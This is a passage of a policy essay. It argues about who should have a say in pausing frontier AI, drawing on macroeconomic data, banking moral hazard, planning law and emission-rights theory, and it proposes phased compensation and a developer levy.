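If stakes earn votes at all, imposed stakes like those of the children in Ohio and Chengdu should. But the votes should depend on how much a particular decision changes the stake. If a verified pause makes war less likely, these children have an unusually strong interest in having one, and extra votes on their behalf would be votes for the pause. Their governments could not fairly claim those votes and cast them against it. If a pause would leave one country open to conquest, its children have a strong interest in opposing it, and the best response is to change the pause so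 that it doesn't leave the country exposed. In both cases, protecting the children matters much more than giving their government extra votes.

### A veto over one's own disarmament

Exposure seems to better support a narrower power, which is to refuse an order that would make a country less safe than its rival. Suppose an international body orders the United States to cut its AI computing by 90% and lets China keep all of its own. The Americans could reasonably refuse on those grounds. They would not have the same reason to block an order that both countries cut by 90% at the same time under the same inspections.

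A state could therefore have a right to refuse unequal cuts, and to suspend its own cuts if inspectors find that a rival is cheating, but not a right to block a common limit. The distinction between unequal cuts and a common limit is not always clear, because equal percentage cuts can favour whoever is ahead, and a state could call almost any limit unequal. An arbitrator would have to decide whether a limit is fair, and a frightened government may not trust one.

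A full veto over its own disarmament would give a country too much power. If its models could kill everyone, a right to keep building them would let it put everyone at risk. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty comes close to granting such a veto, since it lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An exit clause in an AI treaty would need at least a longer notice period, with inspections continuing throughout.

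This right to refuse unequal cuts also doesn't grow with exposure. New Zealand could object to an order to switch off its cyber defences while its neighbours kept theirs, just as the United States could. A state therefore couldn't strengthen its claim by making itself a bigger target.

### What other governments want

In November 2026 Burnham proposed an international agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact, and promised to seek it while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

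- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails would give Britain a vote on whether an American company trains a model. The middle two call for information and inspection, which are claims to protection. The other two would limit what companies build, but the proposal does not yet explain who would enforce them. The compact differs less from the White House accord than the speeches suggest. Both call for outside checks on developers, but under the accord the company hires the auditor, who reports to its board, while under the compact governments and the public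 would also learn about the risks.

Burnham's case for acting now rests partly on a briefing from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also called for global action at the G20 summit in November 2025. He proposed a compact based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, with strict limits on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism, as Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20* reported.

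Britain presents itself as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*), but it has interests of its own, including DeepMind's jobs and a testing institute whose services it is offering to other countries. It also wants countries to agree on common standards before it passes a dedicated law binding its own companies (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). Burnham says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but most of the world's governments are not members of the G20. Kenya would take part only through the African Union, which has a single seat.

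The security claim does bear on one detail of these proposals, the handling of sensitive information. Inspectors who can examine a frontier model could leak it, and an incident report that explains how a model broke into a hospital's network would help the next attacker. A state whose companies hold the most dangerous models could fairly insist on vetting inspectors, keeping technical details secret and publishing reports only after engineers have fixed the flaws. Those safeguards would protect hospitals in Kenya as well as data centres in the United States.

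## Economic dependence on AI and what reliance is owed

A government with no military rival could still oppose a pause in AI development, because its country's jobs, savings and tax revenue depend on the work continuing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, has made this argument bluntly.

In November 2025, while still in the post, he wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "We can't afford to go backwards", as Asianet Newsable reported. Some readers thought he was hinting at a government rescue of AI companies, but he replied that he had already opposed bailouts and didn't believe the companies needed one. In May 2026, after leaving the White House, he wrote that AI had made up 75% of American growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) quotes his conclusion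 that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy".

By September Sacks was chairing the President's council of science advisers and seemed less worried. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies to go ahead when they wanted to slow down together. He objected only to their wanting the government to waive antitrust law and create an approval process that would override product liability. But if stopping AI would halt the economy, it would do so whether the companies or the government ordered the stop.

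Sacks doesn't ask for extra votes for anybody, but any economic argument for giving them to the frontier states would have to start from a claim like his, so it matters whether that claim is true.

### How much of American growth comes from AI

The 75% figure is based on official data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at an annual rate of 2.0%. Bove calculates that information-processing equipment, software, and research and development together contributed 1.52 percentage points, or 76% of that growth.

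These categories include a lot besides AI, such as ordinary office computers, payroll software and research on new drugs. They were also growing before the AI boom. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, a briefing from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, finds that a similar group of categories added about 0.4 points to growth in an average year from 2007 to 2019. Subtracting that from Bove's 1.52 would lower AI's share to roughly 56%.

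Imports further lower AI's contribution to GDP growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so if an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports each rise by $1 million and American GDP stays the same. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. The table uses its estimates for two quarters, as reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), with shares of growth calculated from the official growth rates.

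| Quarter | Growth (annual rate) | AI investment before imports | AI investment after imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.5% | 0.75 points (150% of growth) | 0.14 points (28%) |
| January–March 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 points (56%) | 0.73 points (35%) |

The 150% figure shows why a share of growth is a poor measure of dependence. When growth is close to zero, almost any sector can account for all of it. Growth estimates also change as better data come in. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered first-quarter growth from 2.0% to 1.6%, and a later revision raised it to 2.1%.

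In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew by 4.3%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. He left out data centre construction, which would add something. Even so, AI investment directly contributed little to the fastest growth of the year.

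Other economists' estimates for 2025 vary widely. Gizmodo reports that Jason Furman of Harvard attributed 92% of growth in the first half of that year to information-processing equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs thought AI investment had added "basically zero" over the whole year. The estimates differ partly because Furman did not subtract imports. The ING economist Knightley, also before subtracting imports, calculates that technology investment accounted for 44% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026 on a narrow definition and 50% on a broad one.

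The figures that subtract imports are the right measure of what Americans would lose from a halt, because a company that stopped buying Taiwanese servers would reduce production mostly in Taiwan. Other countries depend on the American boom too. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip. If economic dependence earned votes on a pause, Taiwan and South Korea would have a claim to many of them.

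### What a halt would cost

AI investment's contribution to GDP growth measures only how much growth would be lost if that investment stopped rising. Suppose the US-produced part of AI investment grew from 1% of GDP to 1.5% in a year, adding half a point to growth. If it stayed at 1.5% the next year, growth would lose that half point. If it fell to zero, GDP would be 1.5% smaller before anything else adjusted, so a complete halt could reduce GDP by more than the growth figures suggest.

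A fall in share prices would add to the damage, because people spend less when their savings lose value. EPI estimates that American households own about $40 trillion of shares. If prices fell by a quarter, which would bring them closer to their usual relation to profits, households would lose $10 trillion. People cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar lost, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), Chinn estimates that growth would fall by a similar amount, about two thirds of a percentage point, if household wealth merely stayed flat in 2026.

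EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* finds that the effects of investment and share prices together add more than a percentage point to growth. Suddenly losing that growth could tip a weak economy into recession, which supports what Sacks wrote in 2025, but it would fall far short of halting the economy.

The loss would also shrink over time, because people and materials would move to other work. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, criticises commentators who subtract data centres from growth and assume everything else would stay the same. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes businesses that cannot find construction workers, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports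 that investment in housing fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter as data centres squeezed out home building. If companies stopped building data centres, some of the electricians who work on them would build houses instead, though not immediately and perhaps not in the same state.

Finance may be the greater danger. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.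 The Bank thinks these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

EPI was less concerned about this earlier in the year, because companies were still funding most of the investment from profits. The Bank's figures are more recent and reflect much heavier borrowing, so they deserve more weight.

A pause would lower expectations of AI revenue, but so would disappointing results. In one week that November, the companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value, although AI development had not paused. The Bank also lists more capable AI models among the threats to the financial system, because of the cyberattacks they make possible. Its warning is therefore a reason to worry about continuing AI development as well as about stopping it suddenly.

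### Withdrawing slowly

Suppose a patient has taken a sedative every night for ten years and could have seizures if he stopped suddenly. A good doctor will lower the dose over several months. The danger of withdrawal is a reason to taper, but it doesn't entitle the drug's manufacturer to a say in whether the patient should stop.

The economic argument against a pause likewise contains two claims. The first, that a sudden stop would hurt many people, is true and is a good reason to stop carefully. The second is that the companies and governments that built the dependence should therefore decide whether to stop. That doesn't follow, because the people who would be hurt are mostly electricians, savers and staff at ordinary firms. If their losses earned a say in the decision, that say would belong to them, and they would also have to consider what AI might do to them if development continued.

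A government that represents these people could protect their incomes by asking for a slower or better-funded pause. It would not need more power than other governments over whether to pause.

### Too big to stop

The second claim would also encourage companies and governments to make the economy more dependent on AI. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. The standard example is a bank so large that the government won't risk letting it fail.

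In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and protected even deposits above the insured limit. A senior regulator then told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that the share prices of the banks thought to be covered rose by about 1.3% on the news, as investors valued a guarantee that nobody had paid for.

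In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (2013), Brewer and Jagtiani studied eight mergers that each produced a bank with more than $100 billion in assets. They estimated that the buyers paid at least $15 billion extra, which they took to be the value of becoming too big to fail.

Sacks's opposition to bailouts doesn't remove this problem. A government that would never pause AI because the economy depends on it is protecting developers from a large loss, even if it never gives them any money. Suppose a data centre would make a profit of $2 billion if AI development continues and lose $6 billion if there is a pause. With a 30% chance of a pause, the developer expects to lose $0.4 billion (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6) and doesn't build. Now suppose the industry grows until a pause would do so much economic damage that the chance of one falls to 20%.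 The developer then expects to gain $0.4 billion (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6) and builds, which makes a pause even more damaging.

In response to the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring the largest banks to hold extra capital and write plans for their own orderly failure. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to file plans for a pause, showing which services they would keep running, which contracts they could cancel and how they would pay their staff.

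Companies that were rescued in 2008 often lost power as a result. When the insurer AIG was about to collapse, the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government took a stake of nearly 80% in the company. The government rescued AIG because of its importance to the economy, but few people, if any, thought that importance entitled AIG's managers to a vote on financial regulation.

### Permits and hardship in planning law

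Councils frequently change planning rules, and landowners who relied on the old ones often object. In most American states, an owner who holds a valid permit and has spent a substantial amount on building in good faith has a vested right to finish, even if the council changes the rules.

Spending money on a project without a permit does not by itself give a developer the right to build. Avco, a California developer, had spent more than $2 million on drains, streets and utilities for a coastal development when a new law required another permit. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Avco had no vested right to build without the new permit, because it had not yet obtained a building permit. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since they have spent a great deal but no public authority has promised that they may train their next models.

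A developer could object that it had no permit to apply for because nobody required one. That would be fair if a government wanted to punish it for models it had already trained. But landowners usually have no right to have the current rules continue, and a developer that began a training run knowing that governments were discussing a pause would find it hard to show good faith.

Planning law has pauses too. In the 1980s the agency that regulates building around Lake Tahoe stopped most construction on sensitive land for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Owners demanded compensation, and in 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a temporary moratorium did not automatically entitle them to any. Some of them had bought their plots years earlier to retire on, so the ruling hurt people who were not speculators.

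Owners may also ask for an exception, known as a variance, if a rule causes them unusual hardship. Hardship they brought on themselves, such as by buying a plot that was already too small to build on, is usually not enough. In New York, an owner who wants to put land to a forbidden use, such as a shop on a residential street, must show that the hardship is not self-created. An owner who only wants to build slightly too close to the boundary can still get permission, although the board will count self-created hardship against the request.

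New York's distinction applies well to AI. A firm that chose to adopt an AI model and asks for six extra months to replace it is like the owner with the boundary problem, and a regulator could reasonably grant the request. A developer that has already signed contracts and therefore asks to continue a training run the pause is meant to stop is like an owner asking for a forbidden use.

### Who was there first

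Some courts have given a weaker claim to people who knowingly move next to a smelly or noisy business and then complain about it, which lawyers call coming to the nuisance. An AI developer might hope to use this idea, since it was training models before anyone proposed a pause.

Spur Industries ran a cattle feedlot some distance from Phoenix. A developer, Del Webb, later built the retirement community of Sun City on cheap farmland nearby and kept expanding it until the flies and smell reached the new houses. In 1972 the Arizona Supreme Court ordered the feedlot to move because it endangered the residents' health, but made Del Webb pay the reasonable cost of moving because the developer had brought the residents there.

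Being somewhere first may earn nothing. Hadacheck owned a brickyard outside Los Angeles, and the city grew until it surrounded the yard. He said his land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else. In 1915 the US Supreme Court upheld the city's ban on brickmaking in the area without requiring compensation.

AI developers have a weaker case than either owner. The people their models might kill did not move closer to a data centre, and they have nowhere to move to get away. On this measure, the farmer was there first and the developer came to her. Someone who buys data centres in late 2026, when governments are already discussing limits, has also come to the risk of a pause, much as Del Webb came to the flies.

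### Emission rights for past emitters

Countries that limit pollution have to decide how to divide the emissions they still allow. Under grandfathering, those who emitted most in the past get the most permits. The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 by giving companies most of their permits free, largely according to past emissions. Many power companies then raised their prices as if they had bought the permits, and kept the extra revenue.

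The philosopher Luc Bovens defends a limited form of grandfathering in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke thought that people could acquire land by working it, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. Bovens applies this to the atmosphere. When it seemed able to absorb all the carbon anyone wanted to emit, countries that built industries around cheap fuel were taking nothing from anyone else, so they gained some claim to continue. Once the atmosphere became scarce, their claim had to shrink, but Bovens argues that it should not end immediately, because people have built their lives on it.

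Carl Knight is sympathetic to grandfathering for a different reason. In *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), he argues that people in high-emitting countries usually lose more by cutting their emissions to a given level. Someone in a suburb without buses loses more by giving up her car than someone who never had one loses by going without. Such losses matter under most theories of justice, so past emissions can strengthen a claim to emit. But Knight treats past emissions as only one consideration among several, including basic needs and ability to pay, and he thinks they may matter most when dividing permits among rich countries. An American would lose more in the transition than an Ethiopian, but the Ethiopian needs the energy more.

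If a treaty limited each country to half the computing it used for training AI in 2026, a country that had used 80 units could use 40, and one that had used 2 could use 1. Knight's reasoning might support giving the first country longer to adjust, but it would hardly support a permanent advantage of forty to one.

Bovens's argument applies less well to AI, because it depends on emitters having had good reason to think they were harming nobody. Most of the investment in frontier AI came after researchers, and several of the companies themselves, began warning that the technology could kill people. Grandfathering also assumes that some level of the activity is safe enough to share out. If one more training run could cause a catastrophe, nobody should get a permit for it, whatever they have trained before.

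Neither Bovens nor Knight thinks that past emitters should have more votes on how much can be emitted in total. Past emitters who asked for such votes would be claiming control over the limit, rather than the protection they would claim by asking for permits for the remaining emissions.

### Importance as one factor in a negotiation

The closest international law comes to giving economic dependence some weight is in its rules on activities that could harm other countries. In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover lawful activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border, and no treaty has made them binding.

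Under these articles, a state that plans a risky activity must assess the danger and notify the states that it might harm. It should then wait up to six months for their replies before authorising the activity. If they object, both sides must seek a solution based on "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists what they should consider:

- how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether anyone could prevent or repair it;
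- how important the activity is, weighing its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin against the potential harm to the others;
- the risk to the environment;
- how far each side is prepared to help pay for prevention;
- whether the activity would still be viable after paying for prevention, and whether the state could do it elsewhere or replace it with something else;
- what standards the affected states apply to similar activities of their own.

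The second factor would let the United States cite the jobs and growth that depend on AI. But the article requires weighing those advantages against the harm, and the first factor concerns whether anyone could repair the damage, which nobody could do after an extinction. The fifth factor would also count against a frontier state that could get much of the benefit from existing models.

If the talks fail, the articles let the state of origin go ahead as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The Commission explains that a different rule would in effect give those states a veto. This seems a reasonable compromise for a dam or a chemical plant, since the affected states can still sue over the damage. It is much less reasonable when the damage might leave nobody alive to sue. Someone applying the articles to frontier AI could keep the duties to assess, notify and negotiate,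 but drop the right to proceed.

### What each claimant could fairly ask for

These examples suggest that reliance can earn five things, from weakest to strongest: notice, a hearing, time to adjust, money, and a veto. How much a party gets should depend on how far it chose its exposure and how badly it would be hurt.

| Claimant | Notice | Hearing | Phase-in | Compensation | Veto over a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
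| Workers | Yes | Yes, through unions or worker representatives | Yes | Lost wages and retraining | No |
| Savers | Yes, including what their funds hold | Yes, through their funds | Time to move their money | A floor under pensions, not under share prices | No |
| Dependent firms | Yes | Yes | Yes, with continued use of existing models where safe | Loans, and grants for firms that competitors forced to switch | No |
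| Founders and large investors | Yes | Yes | Only for an orderly shutdown | Only for property the government takes for its own use | No |

Workers have the strongest claim of the four. An electrician who moved her family to a data-centre site chose to do so, but most jobs carry some risk of ending, and she can't spread that risk across many jobs at once. As Anderson argues with her example of the uninsured driver, even people who chose badly should not end up destitute.

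Savers who never chose AI have a good claim too, but compensating them for every fall in share prices would mostly benefit the rich, who own most of the shares, and would encourage everyone to hold more AI stocks. Protecting a minimum pension would cost far less and reach those who need it. Firms that depend on AI mainly need time to adjust. An accountancy firm that adopted AI only after its rivals halved their prices has a better claim to a grant than one that switched first, but a regulator would often struggle to tell them apart, and every firm would say it had held out.

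Founders should get a hearing, because they know things the regulator doesn't. If the government took over their data centres for its own research, it should pay for them, as it would for land it took to build a road. But Hadacheck got nothing when Los Angeles banned brickmaking in the district where he had his brickyard, and it is hard to see why a founder should get more for losing the right to put people's lives at risk.

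Phasing in a pause delays its full effect. At the earlier valuation of $1 million a life, a delay that raised the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point would cost about $800 billion, while a recession that shrank American GDP by 1% would cost about $310 billion. A long phase-in is therefore worthwhile only for activities that are not very dangerous.

Advance notice of a restriction can also make things worse. Landowners who hear that a council is about to restrict building sometimes rush to pour their foundations, and councils prevent this by freezing permits before they consult. An AI developer with twelve months' warning could similarly rush to finish its largest training run.

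The people with the strongest claims to time to adjust rely mostly on things that are less dangerous to continue. An accountant needs the model her firm already uses, and nobody outside the industry depends on a model that doesn't exist yet. A government could stop new frontier training at once but let companies keep running existing models that it considered safe. It could also wind down construction over a year or two. The electricians would still lose work eventually, but some could move to housing or power lines before their contracts ended.

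### Who would pay

If taxpayers paid the whole cost of ending the AI boom, the people who had profited from it would leave that cost to others. If the companies had to pay when a pause began, many would have just lost most of their expected income and might be bankrupt.

Deposit insurance avoids this by collecting the money early. American banks pay premiums into a fund that protects ordinary depositors if a bank fails, while the bank's shareholders lose their money. Frontier developers could similarly pay a levy into a fund for workers and dependent firms. A one-off charge of 1% on the $3 trillion that five large technology companies have committed to future spending would raise $30 billion, enough to pay 300,000 workers $50,000 a year for two years.

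The companies would pass some of the levy on commitments to customers through higher prices, which seems fair to voluntary users but less fair to firms that had to switch. The levy would also make each new commitment a little more expensive, whereas giving votes for commitments would reward them. Companies might respond by moving spending off their books, which the Bank of England's worries about hidden liabilities suggest they know how to do, so an auditor would have to count leases and guarantees as well as purchases.

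The levy could not cover everyone. For a general recession, EPI recommends the usual remedies of lower interest rates and more aid to struggling families, which taxpayers would fund. EPI would also let the central bank lend to markets broadly, but not rescue particular firms.

Chip workers in Taiwan and South Korea would also need help, but American law gives them no claim on an American fund. A treaty that ordered a pause could require each country to put part of its levy into a common pool, divided according to jobs lost. The countries with the largest AI industries would pay the most.
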